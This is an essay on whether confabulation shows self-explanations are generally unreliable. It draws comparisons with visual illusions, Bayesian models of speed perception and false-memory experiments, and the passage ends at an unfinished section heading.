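# Does confabulation show that self-explanations are generally unreliable?

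## The question, the terms and the inference

A self-explanation is a person's or a system's own account of what caused its choice, answer or behaviour. For example, a company director might tell a colleague that she hired Tim rather than Arya because Tim came across as more confident and had more relevant experience on his CV. She may be right about what moved her. She may also be confabulating, which means giving a false or ill-grounded account without intending to deceive. In *Stranger than Fiction*, the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti (2017) describes the director as confabulating. Arya performed just as well and her CV showed just as much experience, but the director chose Tim because of a bias she does not know she has. The director could sincerely give the same explanation whether or not she was confabulating.

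Psychologists have collected many cases of the second kind since the 1970s, and more recently researchers have found language models giving false accounts of how they reached an answer. Some philosophers and psychologists take such cases to show that self-explanations are unreliable in general. Vision scientists also collect errors, in the form of visual illusions, but they use them to study how vision works and do not conclude that people mostly see wrongly. If confabulation supports a more negative conclusion about self-explanation than illusions do about vision, the reason must be something more than the fact that errors occur.

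### Confabulation: false, or only ill-grounded?

The idea of confabulation comes from neurology. Murray and Finocchiaro recount in *These Confabulations Are Guaranteed to Improve Your Marriage!* that the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described patients with persistent "illusions of memory" in the late nineteenth century. One patient, who plainly could not move about, said she had been for a walk. The word came somewhat later. Strijbos and de Bruin (2015), in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, credit it to the German neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke, who used it for false memory reports by people with the amnesia named after Korsakoff.

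Bortolotti gives a typical clinical case, modelled on a real one. Henry, whose frontal lobes are damaged, has been married for thirty years and has four children. He says he has been married for four months. When someone asks how he can already have four children, he answers that they are adopted. He believes both claims. The first fills a gap in his memory, and the second defends the first against a challenge.

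Neurologists and psychiatrists extended the word "confabulation" to other disorders, including the explanations that some split-brain patients give for their actions. Its use for healthy people largely followed Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a review best known for shoppers who explained their choices among identical stockings. The philosopher John Doris instead calls the everyday cases "rationalizations", to distinguish them from the clinical ones.

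Writers also disagree about what makes an account a confabulation. Some definitions require a false belief or an inaccurate story. Others do not mention falsehood and require only that the speaker lacks proper grounds. In one of these, by the psychologists Max Coltheart and Martha Turner, a person confabulates when she does not know the answer to a question, or has no access to it, but sincerely answers instead of saying "I don't know". Another, William Hirstein's influential account, has six conditions: the person makes a claim, believes it, holds it on poor grounds, does not know that the grounds are poor, should know it, and is confident.

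The best argument for leaving falsehood out of the definition of confabulation is that a confabulated claim can be true by luck. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. Murray and Finocchiaro imagine a patient who says this of his son when, by coincidence, an impostor really has replaced him. The patient has no evidence of the swap, and his claim seems to be just as much a confabulation as if it were false. Bortolotti also prefers to define confabulations as ill-grounded claims, but adds that most of the cases people discuss are false.

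Hirstein's "should know" condition is harder to apply outside the clinic. Murray and Finocchiaro object that it makes confabulation a malfunction by definition, even though confabulation may often benefit people. The hiring case suggests a further difficulty. To discover her bias, the director would need something like a study comparing many decisions about matched candidates. If nobody has run such a study on her, it is not obvious that she *should* know about the bias.

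The dispute matters because reliability is the share of true outputs that a process gives over a stated range of questions and conditions. If confabulation means ill-grounded explanation, a confabulation can be true, so a count of confabulations is not a count of errors. For example, the director might have no idea what moved her, cite what usually moves directors, and happen to name the real cause.

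To test the director's explanation, an investigator needs to know what produced her choice. Comparing her words with the two CVs can only show whether she described the CVs correctly. Suppose she misread them, came to believe that Tim had more experience, and hired him because of that belief. Her account of her decision is accurate even though her belief about Tim is false, and Bortolotti does not count this as confabulation. Her explanation would be wrong, however, if Tim really did have more experience but this played no part in her decision. She may also take "why did you hire Tim?" as a request to justify the decision rather than explain it, and offer good reasons for hiring him without claiming that she acted on them.

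### Introspection, and what a report is about

Introspection is finding out about one's own mental or internal states in a way that others cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists three minimum conditions that most philosophers accept: the process must aim at knowledge of mental matters, of one's own mind only, and of what is happening now or was happening a moment ago. Many philosophers add further conditions, such as that the process be direct or that it detect a state that already existed.

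A way of knowing one's own states that nobody else can use is not necessarily a good one. The encyclopedia borrows an analogy from the philosopher Crispin Wright, in which one person in a room has her turn with a kaleidoscope. Only she can see the pattern, so the others would naturally ask her about it, but she might be dazzled, or colour-blind without knowing it. Privileged access, the stronger notion, is the ability to know one's own states better than an observer with the same outside evidence could.

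Introspection can also involve inference. *The Evil Demon in the Lab*, a philosophical paper on scepticism about introspection, describes someone who imagines getting no call on her birthday, realises she would be disappointed, and concludes that she hopes for one. She infers her hope from evidence, but no one else could have inferred it in that way. So a finding that people interpret themselves, or that they get something wrong, does not by itself show that they fail to introspect.

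A report about oneself can concern at least three things: a current state ("I feel uneasy about this appointment"), the content of a decision ("I chose Tim"), or the cause of a decision ("I chose Tim because of his experience"). People who argue from confabulation often conflate them.

Reports of current states are usually considered the most reliable self-reports. Nisbett and Wilson doubted people's access to their mental processes, but allowed that people can know their attitudes and present sensations with "near certainty". That probably doesn't hold in every case. *The Evil Demon in the Lab* retells the philosopher Rogers Albritton's story about a blindfolded student at a fraternity initiation. The others tell him that they are about to draw a razor across his throat, but they touch him with an icicle instead. He cries out and for a split second believes that he is in pain, then decides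 that the sensation was one of cold. His expectation misled him about what he was feeling at that moment. Because the story is a thought experiment, it shows only that such mistakes are possible.

Bortolotti argues that people who confabulate about their reasons usually know what they chose. The director has no doubt that she picked Tim, but she lacks information about how the choice came about.

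A person could be very good at reporting her feelings but poor at identifying what caused her choices. The claim that Tim's experience caused the choice implies that if the CVs had been exchanged, with all else equal, Arya would probably have got the job. The director made only one decision and can't observe what would have happened in other circumstances. Bortolotti makes a related point about the documented cases, where the causes are such things as priming, socially conditioned emotion and implicit bias. Nobody experiences their influence directly, and scientists have to infer it from systematic study.

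Some philosophers therefore hold that the causes of behaviour are not something people introspect at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the experiments can be read this way, in which case they don't count against introspection on other matters. *The Evil Demon in the Lab* argues that this is too hasty. Someone who consciously works through an argument and comes to believe its conclusion seems able to know by introspection that the reasoning led to the belief. The paper also cites two experiments by Gabriel Reyes and Jérôme Sackur, which suggest that people sometimes have introspective access to how they steered their attention during a visual search, and to whether they went through items in memory one at a time or all together. If that is right, people can introspect and report some causes, and the useful question is which ones.

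These differences limit what the errors can show. Krista Lawlor, Peter Carruthers and other philosophers have used confabulation about reasons to challenge the authority of people's reports of their own beliefs and desires. Bortolotti replies that people can know they have an attitude without knowing where it came from. Psychologists' practice partly supports her. According to the encyclopedia, many experiments that find people wrong about the causes of their attitudes accept their reports of what those attitudes are. That may be a weakness in the experiments, as the psychologist Daryl Bem complained, but it means they provide no evidence that reports of attitudes are wrong too.

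### From some errors to general unreliability

In its shortest form the inference runs:

1. Some self-explanations are confabulations.
2. Therefore, most self-explanations are unreliable.

Even if people confabulate some self-explanations, most could still be reliable. *The Evil Demon in the Lab* gives the example of a newspaper that sometimes misspells names, but from which readers can still learn that there has been an earthquake. The inference from confabulation to general unreliability therefore needs another premise, and the literature suggests four candidates.

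- The known failures are a fair sample of self-explanations, so their error rate carries over to the rest.
- One and the same process makes the true reports and the false ones.
- Neither the speaker nor the listener can tell a true report from a false one.
- An error need not be frequent; it is enough that it is a live possibility in the case at hand.

The appeal to one process goes back to Nisbett and Wilson. They proposed that people asked about the influence of a stimulus apply a general theory about what such a stimulus usually does, rather than consult a memory of how it affected them. Strijbos and de Bruin describe the view that later writers built on this, in which confabulations and accurate accounts are both products of self-interpretation, which fails in the first case and succeeds in the second.

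If the same process produces both confabulated and ordinary self-explanations, we cannot defend the ordinary ones by saying that confabulators use a broken or substitute faculty. But this does not establish an error rate, since a single process could be right nine times in ten or one time in ten. If people explain themselves using common-sense theory, they will tend to be right when the real cause is one that common sense would name, and wrong when it is something odd. How often they are right then depends largely on how often everyday behaviour has odd causes, which cannot be learned from a description of the process.

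The claim that the two kinds of report are indistinguishable comes in several versions. Bortolotti cites the philosopher Robin Scaife, who argues that ill-grounded explanations are very common and virtually impossible to tell from well-grounded ones, and that this should make us worry about self-knowledge. Carruthers stresses how the reports feel to the speaker, noting that some patients offer plain confabulations with the same sense of obviousness that anyone has.

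If that is true, people cannot pick out their bad explanations by how they feel, but it does not follow that many of their explanations are bad. If one banknote in a thousand is a perfect forgery, nobody can find it by eye, but the other 999 are still good. Scaife's argument gets its force from the further claim that confabulation is "very common", and that claim needs its own evidence. *The Evil Demon in the Lab* makes a further objection to Carruthers, which is that a convincing error in one case does not remove one's reason for belief in the others. When a wall looks red in apparently good light, one has a reason to think it is red, even on the rare occasion when it is white.

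Doris is the one who appeals to live possibility, and he draws a different conclusion from it. His argument is about defeaters, which are causes of behaviour that the agent would not accept as reasons for it. He argues that if we cannot rule out a defeater behind an action, we are not justified in treating that action as an exercise of responsible agency. He limits this demand to possibilities that have a non-trivial probability and matter in practice, but *The Evil Demon in the Lab* argues that it is still too strict. Someone with a pineapple allergy might chew a piece of gum and notice that it does not taste of pineapple. A chemist could name a flavouring compound that would make her wrong if the gum contained enough of it, and being wrong would matter to her in practice. She surely knows that the gum does not taste of pineapple, even though she has never heard of the compound and so does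 not know that it is absent.

Whether or not that example settles the matter, Doris's premise could be true even if most self-explanations were true. The premise bears on whether anyone may rely on a particular self-explanation, such as the director's account of hiring Tim. "Most are false" and "none is safe to rely on" are separate conclusions, and evidence for one does not by itself establish the other.

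That leaves the fair-sample premise, the only one of the four that would let us apply an error rate from the laboratory directly to daily life. To assess it, we have to specify what the rate measures.

### Reliable over which questions?

Philosophers met this problem in the theory of justified belief. According to process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. William Alston defined a type of process as reliable if most of the beliefs it would produce, across the many kinds of situation people ordinarily meet, would be true. Conee and Feldman adopt this definition in their 1998 critique of the theory.

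Every episode of forming a belief belongs to many types of process at once, and these types differ in how often they lead to true beliefs. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of believing that one is looking at a computer. The process behind this belief is visual perception, but it is also visual perception under favourable conditions, and visual perception under favourable conditions at this particular place and time. The first type is moderately reliable, the second is highly reliable, and the third is perfectly reliable if it covers only this one true belief. The generality problem is how to determine which type's reliability decides whether the belief is justified. Conee and Feldman insist that a solution must be principled, because it is easy to pick, case by case, whichever type gives the answer one already favoured. No proposal has won general agreement.

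The director's account of her hiring decision raises the same difficulty. It can be classed as a self-explanation, as a self-explanation of a choice between two people, or as a self-explanation of a choice between near-equal candidates by someone with an unsuspected bias. Explanations of the last type may be very inaccurate, but that would be weak evidence about self-explanations in general. *The Evil Demon in the Lab* illustrates this with money. If forged hundred-dollar bills were common enough, people could not know that a bill they held was real, but they could still know that they were holding a penny.

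A reader can judge how far to trust self-explanations without solving the generality problem, by asking how often they are correct over one stated range of cases and then over another. Some psychologists have taken a similar approach. Von Eckhardt (2017), in *Introspection, psychology of*, reports that K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon modelled how people generate introspective reports and used the model to identify the conditions under which those reports are reliable. The choice of range still needs a principled basis, which rules out a sceptic choosing it by looking for failures or a defender narrowing it until only successes remain.

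The figure also depends on whether silences count. If reliability is the share of outputs that are true, they don't. A source that often stays silent is unreliable in the sense that it often gives no answer, but it can still be a good source of knowledge. *The Evil Demon in the Lab* gives another example, a taciturn neighbour who is nearly always right when he does speak. Similarly, a person who says "I don't know why I did that" has not given a false explanation, and an experiment that presses everyone for an answer may turn some honest admissions of ignorance into errors.

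Researchers deliberately drew the laboratory cases from a narrow range. To catch a false explanation, an experimenter must control a real cause, and the most revealing cause is one that people would never guess. Strijbos and de Bruin say that the confabulation studies are designed to tease out subliminal influences, and they report much controversy over how far the findings generalise. Nisbett and Wilson, in a passage that Bortolotti quotes, named a class of influences to which people should be "particularly blind", including the order and position of the items being judged. These cases are well suited to showing that people can lack access to a cause, but as a sample of self-explanations they suffer from a selection effect, a distortion caused by choosing cases for a particular feature, here the likelihood of error.

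Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that on questions chosen because people were expected to fail, 75% of self-explanations are false, and that such questions make up 2% of the self-explanations people give in a day. Write $w$ for that 2%, $e_t$ for the error rate on the tested questions and $e_r$ for the error rate on all the rest. The overall error rate is then

$$E = w\,e_t + (1-w)\,e_r .$$

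The tested questions contribute 0.02 × 0.75, or 1.5 percentage points, to the overall error rate. If people err 10% of the time on everything else, the rest contributes 0.98 × 0.10, or 9.8 points, and the overall rate is 11.3%. If they err 60% of the time instead, the overall rate is 60.3%. The experiment would give the same result in both cases, even though people mostly explain themselves correctly in the first and incorrectly in the second.

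A sceptic who says that most self-explanations are false is claiming an overall error rate above 50%. If answers to the tested kind of question make up 2% of self-explanations and 75% of them are false, she is right only if more than about 49.5% of the rest are false too. That is half a percentage point lower than the rate she needed before the experiment. Her case would be stronger if such answers made up more than 2% of self-explanations, but if only 10% of the rest were false, the share would have to be about 62% before most self-explanations were false.

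The defender is in no better position, since the 75% figure doesn't show that the remainder is accurate. People's confidence in their everyday explanations comes mainly from occasions when nobody knew the true cause or checked. To determine $e_r$, researchers have to test self-explanations on ordinary questions as well, with the cause known in advance, and to determine $w$ they have to find out which questions people ordinarily answer.

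## Visual illusions: errors that show how seeing works

In *Meditations* (1641), Descartes set out to doubt everything he could, beginning with his senses. He wrote that they sometimes deceive us, and that "we should never fully trust those who have deceived us even once". This is the inference from some errors to general distrust, applied to the senses instead of self-explanation. Read literally, his claim is modest, because a source can be right nearly every time and still not deserve full trust.

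Descartes thought that the senses may deceive us about things that are small or far away, but that they leave no doubt about plenty of other things. To doubt those as well, he had to suppose that he might be dreaming, or that a powerful demon was deceiving him. He took ordinary errors of sight as a reason to distrust sight only in the kinds of cases where they occur.

Illusions also appear in a different philosophical argument, the argument from illusion, which concerns what we see rather than how often we see it correctly. A. J. Ayer gave a well-known version in *The Foundations of Empirical Knowledge* (1940). A straight stick half under water looks bent. The viewer seems to see something bent, but the stick is straight, so the viewer must directly see something else, a "sense-datum". Seeing this stick can also be just like seeing one that really is bent, so the argument concludes that we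 directly see sense-data in both cases.

J. L. Austin replied in *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962) that the viewer sees a stick partly in water, which looks the way such sticks look, so nothing bent need be there. He added that two experiences can be alike without having the same kind of object, as when a piece of soap looks just like a lemon.

We can set this dispute aside here, because we have to measure how often vision errs and under which conditions. Whether Ayer's argument or Austin's reply succeeds, people might misjudge the shapes of many sticks or very few.

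### The Müller-Lyer illusion

The German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer devised the best-known illusion of length in 1889. It consists of two lines of equal length, one with fins at each end that fold back over the line and the other with fins that open outwards. The line with the outward fins looks longer. To measure the error, an experimenter varies the length of one line until a person judges the two to be equal, then compares their real lengths.

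In a large cross-cultural study in the 1960s, Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits found that people in Evanston, Illinois, judged the lines equal when the one with arrowheads was about a fifth longer. San foragers in the Kalahari showed hardly any effect. Later research suggests that people in all cultures are susceptible, so the size of the cultural difference is still disputed.

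An error of a fifth is large, but it affects only one property of the figure, and in a predictable direction. The same viewers correctly see that there are two lines and which one has the arrowheads.

The psychologist Richard Gregory proposed that the visual system treats the fins as perspective cues. Tails resemble the far corner of a room, and arrowheads resemble the near corner of a building. When two objects cast images of the same size, the more distant one must be larger, so a process that normally corrects for distance would make the line that seems further away look longer. A rival explanation, which doesn't involve depth, is that the visual system locates the end of a line partly by averaging over the marks around it. This would shift the apparent ends inwards for arrowheads and outwards for tails.

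The averaging account better explains why an illusion still occurs when circles replace the fins, since circles don't look like corners. Gregory's account would explain why people who grow up among rectangular buildings are more susceptible, if they really are. For more than a century, psychologists have been able to measure the illusion and predict when it will occur, but they still don't agree on its mechanism.

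### Why faint patterns look slow

An illusion of speed has led to more exact theories of vision. When two striped patterns drift past at the same speed, the one with less contrast between its light and dark stripes usually looks slower. *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) explains this and several related illusions by assuming that the visual system's measurements of motion are noisy and that slow motion is more common than fast motion.

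Their model combines each measurement with a prior, which is a probability distribution over speeds before any measurement comes in. The prior is a bell curve centred on zero, with negative speeds standing for motion in the opposite direction. Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior probability of each speed by the probability of getting this measurement if that were the true speed. When the noise also follows a bell curve, the product peaks at

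$$\hat v = m\,\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma^2},$$

where $m$ is the measurement, $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance of the prior and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. (The full model handles motion in two dimensions and works from changes in brightness across the image. This is its one-dimensional form.)

Suppose the measurement is 10 and the prior variance is 9. If the noise variance is 1, the estimate is 10 × 9/10, or 9. If the noise variance is 9, the estimate is 10 × 9/18, or 5. The same measurement counts for less when it is noisier, so the estimate ends up closer to zero. Low contrast has this effect because a faint pattern gives a weaker signal against the same background noise. In the model of Weiss and colleagues, the effective noise variance is inversely proportional to the square of the contrast, so cutting the contrast to a third would raise the noise variance from 1 to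 9.

The rule might look like a defect, since the raw measurement is at least right on average. But being right on average is compatible with being far out each time. With a noise variance of 9, the raw measurement has an average squared error of 9. The rule halves the measurement. If the true speed is $v$ and the noise is $n$, and the two are independent, the average squared error becomes

$$E\left[\left(\frac{v+n}{2}-v\right)^2\right]=\frac{E[n^2]+E[v^2]}{4}=\frac{9+9}{4}=4.5 .$$

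So the rule that creates the illusion also halves the average squared error. Half of the remaining error comes from noise and half from the slowing.

This holds only if real speeds follow the prior. For an object moving at a particular speed $v$, the rule's average squared error is $(v^2+9)/4$, which is less than the raw measurement's 9 only when the object moves more slowly than about 5.2 in either direction. If speeds follow the prior, about 92% of them meet that condition. For an object moving at 10, the rule's average squared error is 27.25, about three times that of the raw measurement. If most things moved that fast, the same rule would make vision much worse.

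Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for their prior or their noise model. Other work offers some support. Freeman and Powell (2022), in *Perceived speed at low luminance*, cite an analysis of films and videos that found mostly slow movement. A review, *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, reports that their model does better on average than one with no prior when tested on naturalistic images, and that it also produces the illusions.

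The best evidence for the model comes from a stranger illusion. A narrow rhombus that slides horizontally appears to move horizontally when it is bold, but diagonally when it is faint. A fat rhombus appears to move horizontally whether it is bold or faint. Seen locally, a straight edge reveals only its motion perpendicular to itself, so the visual system has to combine information from several edges. Earlier researchers had proposed different rules for doing this, but to explain the rhombus illusion they would have needed one rule for narrow, faint shapes and another for the rest.

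The Bayesian model uses one rule for both narrow and fat rhombuses. The edges of a narrow rhombus are nearly parallel, so together they give little information about its overall motion, and when the image is faint the prior shifts the estimate towards a slower, diagonal motion. The edges of a fat rhombus differ more in direction, so they give more information about its motion. Weiss and colleagues showed three people a series of faint rhombuses from narrow to fat, and their reported directions of motion shifted much as the model predicted.

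The model has one free parameter, the ratio of the noise to the spread of the prior, which the researchers adjusted by hand for each experiment. The experiments could still have contradicted the model, because it doesn't predict at any setting that people will see the narrow rhombus more accurately than the fat one, or the faint one more accurately than the bold one. Wilson Geisler, a vision scientist who wrote a commentary on the paper, concluded that many such illusions may be exactly what a rational perceptual system would produce.

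The case also shows why vision scientists look for errors. When the image is bold and the shape is fat, several of the proposed rules give the correct answer, so seeing the motion correctly doesn't reveal which rule people's vision follows. The rules give different answers for narrow, faint shapes, where people misjudge the motion. A collection of illusions is therefore selected for errors, as the laboratory cases of confabulation are, and nobody would use it to estimate how often people misjudge motion.

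### Findings that do not fit

Later experiments have made the Bayesian account less secure than it looked in 2002. A prior that peaks at zero speed can only make a faint pattern look slower. Hassan and Hammett, in *Perceptual biases are inconsistent with Bayesian encoding of speed in the human visual system* (2015), asked five people to compare the speeds of patterns at 10% and 70% contrast. The faint pattern looked slower when two or four stripes passed each second, but faster when sixteen did. In dimmer light, the switch happened at a lower speed.

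They also found no significant difference in how finely people could distinguish speeds at the two contrasts. On the Bayesian account, faint patterns look slow because measurements of them are less precise, so people should have found their speeds harder to tell apart. The study had five observers, so its failure to find a difference is weak evidence against this account, while the reversal at high speed was much clearer.

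Hassan and Hammett favour an older explanation, the ratio model. In this model, the visual system estimates speed from the relative activity of two channels, one most sensitive to slow change and the other to fast change. Lowering the contrast reduces activity proportionately less in the channel that is more sensitive to the stimulus, so slow patterns look slower and fast ones look faster.

However, the reversal has been hard to reproduce. The psychologist Peter Thompson reported it in 1982, failed to find it in a later study with Leland Stone, and found it again with other colleagues in 2006. *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception* (Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès, 2014) tested six people over five days and found that lower contrast reduced apparent speed in nearly every condition. One person showed a reversal at the highest speed and lowest contrasts, but it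 was not statistically significant.

Their own data still posed a problem for the Bayesian model. In comparisons between faint patterns, the effect of contrast shrank as speed rose, but in comparisons between bolder ones it grew. A single prior over speeds cannot produce both results. The ratio model alone could not account for the results either, but Sotiropoulos and colleagues got a better fit by passing the speeds through a version of it and then applying the prior.

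Dim light raises a separate problem for the Bayesian model. Freeman and Powell found that dim patterns look too fast: they had to move about 15 to 20% more slowly than bright ones to appear equally fast. The model could explain this only if people measured speed more precisely in dim light. At first they seemed to, but they were using apparent contrast as a cue, because it varied with speed in dim light. When the experimenters removed that cue, people distinguished speeds equally well in bright and dim light, but dim patterns still looked too fast by the same amount.

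When Freeman and Powell added visual noise to the display, people became worse at distinguishing speeds and the patterns looked slower, as the Bayesian model predicts. They concluded that the visual system does combine measurements with a prior, but that things like brightness skew the measurements.

Rideaux and Welchman (2020) challenge the prior most directly in *But Still It Moves*. They trained a small artificial neural network to judge the speed and direction of moving photographs, and showed it fast and slow motion equally often. It still judged low-contrast patterns to be slower. So did a second network trained mostly on fast motion. When they altered the training images so that slow motion came with high contrast, the bias reversed.

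Their explanation is that neighbouring points in natural images tend to have similar brightness. When an image moves faster, points that are farther apart pass the same spot within a given time. These points tend to differ more in brightness, so contrast over time is higher. Low contrast is therefore a sign of slow motion, and a visual system could learn this regardless of how common slow motion is.

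Rideaux and Welchman then tested eight people with a pattern whose speed fluctuated. Their judgements varied even more than with a faint pattern, so a general preference for slow speeds should have made the fluctuating pattern look slower still. The faint pattern looked slower, as usual, but the experimenters detected no such bias for the fluctuating one. It is not obvious how to reconcile this with the slowing that Freeman and Powell produced by adding noise. The two experiments created uncertainty in different ways, which may matter.

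It would be a mistake to defend vision by arguing that its illusions are by-products of an optimal rule, though some of them may be. If the ratio model is right, faint patterns seem to move more slowly as a side effect of how two channels respond, and this need not reduce anyone's average error. Yet nobody on either side of this dispute concludes that people usually misjudge motion, so their confidence in vision must rest on something else.

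### How people know that vision is mostly accurate

It comes largely from checks that do not depend on any theory of how vision works. A person who doubts that the two Müller-Lyer lines are equal can measure them with a ruler. She can run a finger along a table edge to check that it is as straight as it looks. She can reach for a cup, and if it is not where it appeared to be, she will miss. Engineers and surveyors can compare visual estimates with instrument readings.

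In the laboratory, such a check is a known-answer test, in which the experimenter knows the true state independently of what the observer reports. Experiments on speed qualify because the experimenter sets the speed of the pattern. These tests show where people are accurate as well as where they experience illusions. In Hassan and Hammett's comparisons between patterns of equal contrast, people matched the speeds almost perfectly.

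These checks are not equally strong. Successful action can make vision seem more accurate than it is, because people correct their movements as they go. Reaching a cup doesn't show that the first glance located it correctly. Touch is not wholly independent of vision either. Freeman and Powell note that researchers have also used the preference for slow motion to explain illusions in hearing and touch. If two senses share a bias, they can agree even when both are wrong.

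A deeper difficulty is that reading the ruler also relies on sight. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid observed that it would be ridiculous to settle doubts about a man's honesty by asking him whether he was honest. He thought the same of any attempt to prove that our faculties are trustworthy, since the proof would have to use them. Reasoning can't solve the problem, because we have no better guarantee of reason than of sight. Reid held that we are entitled to trust our faculties without first proving them trustworthy.

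William Alston called this problem epistemic circularity. Suppose we argue that vision is reliable because its past reports were mostly correct. We could only have learned that they were correct by relying on perception, even though the argument does not include vision's reliability as a premise. Alston allowed that such an argument can justify its conclusion if perception is in fact reliable. He objected that the same kind of argument could be made for an unreliable source. A crystal-ball gazer who used the ball to check its own past reports could also assemble a perfect record.

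Alston's point would be decisive if the aim were to refute someone who doubts every perception at once. The checks answer a narrower question, and for that purpose they are only partly circular. People find it hard to judge by eye which of two finned lines is longer but easy to see whether the end of a line meets a mark on a ruler, and the Müller-Lyer illusion gives no reason to doubt the second judgement. Measuring the lines could also have shown that the first judgement was wrong, and in this case it did. A gazer who uses the crystal ball to check the ball might never find an error, whereas people using their eyes and a ruler have found many errors in vision.

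To discover an illusion, someone must have seen something correctly, but it does not follow that people see most things correctly. Austin therefore slightly overstates the case when he says that talk of deception makes sense only against a background of general non-deception. The evidence that people usually see correctly is the many ordinary occasions on which a check could have shown that they were wrong and did not.

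### Why knowing about an illusion does not remove it

A person who has just measured the Müller-Lyer lines still sees one as longer, though she no longer believes that it is. This is not surprising if the visual system works by something like the rule for speed. That rule uses a measurement, its noise and a prior, but not the belief that the two patterns are moving equally fast.

Constant, Filevich and Mamassian (2025), in *Long-term perceptual priors drive confidence bias that favors prior-congruent evidence*, describe a proposed difference between expectations people pick up during a task and priors they form over a lifetime. Lifelong priors seem to change more slowly and to be less influenced by what a person knows, but they may still respond to experience. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, a bias that researchers attribute to a prior expectation of slow motion weakened,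 and even reversed, after people watched fast motion between sessions. But when Sotiropoulos and colleagues showed people fast patterns four times as often as slow ones, they found no consistent change over five days.

People also don't seem to feel less sure when a prior expectation partly shapes what they see. Constant and colleagues showed participants faint sets of parallel lines moving behind a circular opening. Such lines tend to look as if they are moving at right angles to their own length, which is the slowest motion that fits what is visible. In preliminary trials, this bias was large enough that the lines had to head roughly 10 to 15 degrees past the boundary between two regions before people were equally likely to judge them as heading for either one.

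In the main experiment, participants made two such judgements in a row and said which they were more confident about. They favoured judgements that the prior had helped to shape, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. This suggests that people cannot tell from their confidence that an answer came partly from expectation. The result does not show that people are especially confident in their illusions, because the prior pointed towards the correct answer in all of these trials.

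Vision thus gives a real example to compare with the forged banknotes. Someone who has never heard of the contrast effect cannot sense that a faint pattern is moving faster than it seems to be, but this does not make her vision any less accurate for the bold shapes she sees most of the day.

### When an error reveals a mechanism without lowering trust

Researchers can learn about a mechanism from an error when rival theories make different predictions about that error. To test the predictions, they need an independent measure of the truth, to find the error's size and direction, and a way to vary the conditions, to find what the error depends on. The apparent slowing of faint moving patterns meets both requirements. Competing theories of it make different predictions about fast motion, dim light and added noise, and experimenters can test each of them.

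The error should lower trust in judgements made under the conditions that produce it. Anyone who learns about the contrast effect has a reason to be less sure how fast a faint pattern is moving. To limit their distrust to those conditions, people need to be able to say where the conditions end, and they need separate evidence that vision is accurate beyond them. They do not need to know the correct theory of the mechanism or be able to feel the error as it happens.

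A defender of self-explanation who compares confabulation with illusions therefore needs a way to check self-explanations, just as a ruler can be used to check the length of a line. Measuring a line takes a few seconds, but checking why the director chose Tim would take a study of many such choices.

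## False memories and the measured accuracy of recall

Memory is harder to check than sight because an event is over by the time anyone asks about it, and usually nobody recorded it. Psychologists therefore tested people on material they had prepared themselves, such as word lists and slides, which they often designed to cause mistakes. The mistakes became famous, and many researchers came to regard memory as untrustworthy in general. In more recent studies of how accurately people recall real events, people did much better than experts had predicted.

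### Remembering a word that was not on the list

In a task that the psychologist James Deese devised in the 1950s, people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "awake", "dream" and "pillow", and then write down as many as they can remember. Many of them include "sleep", which was not on the list. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived the task in *Creating False Memories* (1995). In their first experiment, people recalled the missing word after 40% of the lists, and in their second, which used a larger set of lists, after 55%. On a later recognition test, people accepted the missing words about as often as studied words, and often claimed to remember studying the missing words.

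The 55% error rate applies only to words closely related to all the others on a list but not on it. People correctly recalled about nine of the fifteen words on each list, so more than nine in ten of the words they wrote down were right.

Even that rate varies widely between lists. For *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 such lists, all meant to produce false memories. At least 60% of people falsely recalled the missing word for the most effective lists, but only about 10% did for a list built around "king".

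Lists produce the most false memories when their words strongly bring the missing word to mind. One explanation is that people think of "sleep" while studying the list and later cannot tell whether they read the word or only thought of it. Another is that they store the general meaning of the list as well as the individual words, and "sleep" fits that meaning. Both explanations imply that people must remember something about the list to make the mistake. Studies of amnesia support this. Patients who remember fewer of the words they studied also falsely recognise the missing word less often.

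The review *Escape from illusion* discusses ways to reduce false memories, both while people study and while they try to remember. For example, people falsely remember fewer words if they see a picture with each word they study. They then expect to remember a picture, and can reject a word that brings none to mind. Recall therefore includes judging where a remembered word came from, using whatever evidence people have, and that judgement can go wrong even when much of the underlying memory is good.

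### Suggestions after the event

Information people receive after an event can change what they report about it. In a 1978 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns, people watched slides of a car accident in which a red car stopped at either a stop sign or a yield sign. A later question mentioned one of the signs in passing. When people then had to pick the slide they had seen, 75% chose correctly if the question had named the right sign, compared with 41% if it had named the wrong one.

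Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued in 1985 that such results do not show that the question altered anyone's memory. Suppose half the people remember the sign and half do not. Without a misleading question, the second group will guess, and half of them will be right, so the overall score will be 75%. A misleading question can lower the score to 50% just by leading that group to choose the sign it suggested instead of guessing. The score can fall further if some people who remember the right sign defer to the experimenter.

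To test this, McCloskey and Zaragoza removed the suggested item from the final choice, so that people chose between the original item and a new one. Misled people scored 72%, and the others scored 75%. Later studies found that misleading information slightly reduces accuracy even on this kind of test. The dispute matters for theories of memory, but a detective's leading question may produce a false answer either way.

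Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell went further in 1995 and suggested an entire event. They gave 24 people short accounts of four childhood experiences, three supplied by relatives and one invented, about getting lost in a shopping mall. In later interviews, six people said they remembered all or part of the invented event. Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated the study with 123 people in 2023 and counted false memories in 35% of them. Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin replied that many of the people counted had accepted only a few of the suggested details, and that some might have been describing a real occasion when they got lost.

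These experiments show that a person can sincerely report an event that did not happen. They also involve a relative's apparent testimony and repeated attempts to remember, so the percentages are weak evidence about memories that nobody has tried to influence.

### How much people remember, and how much of it is true

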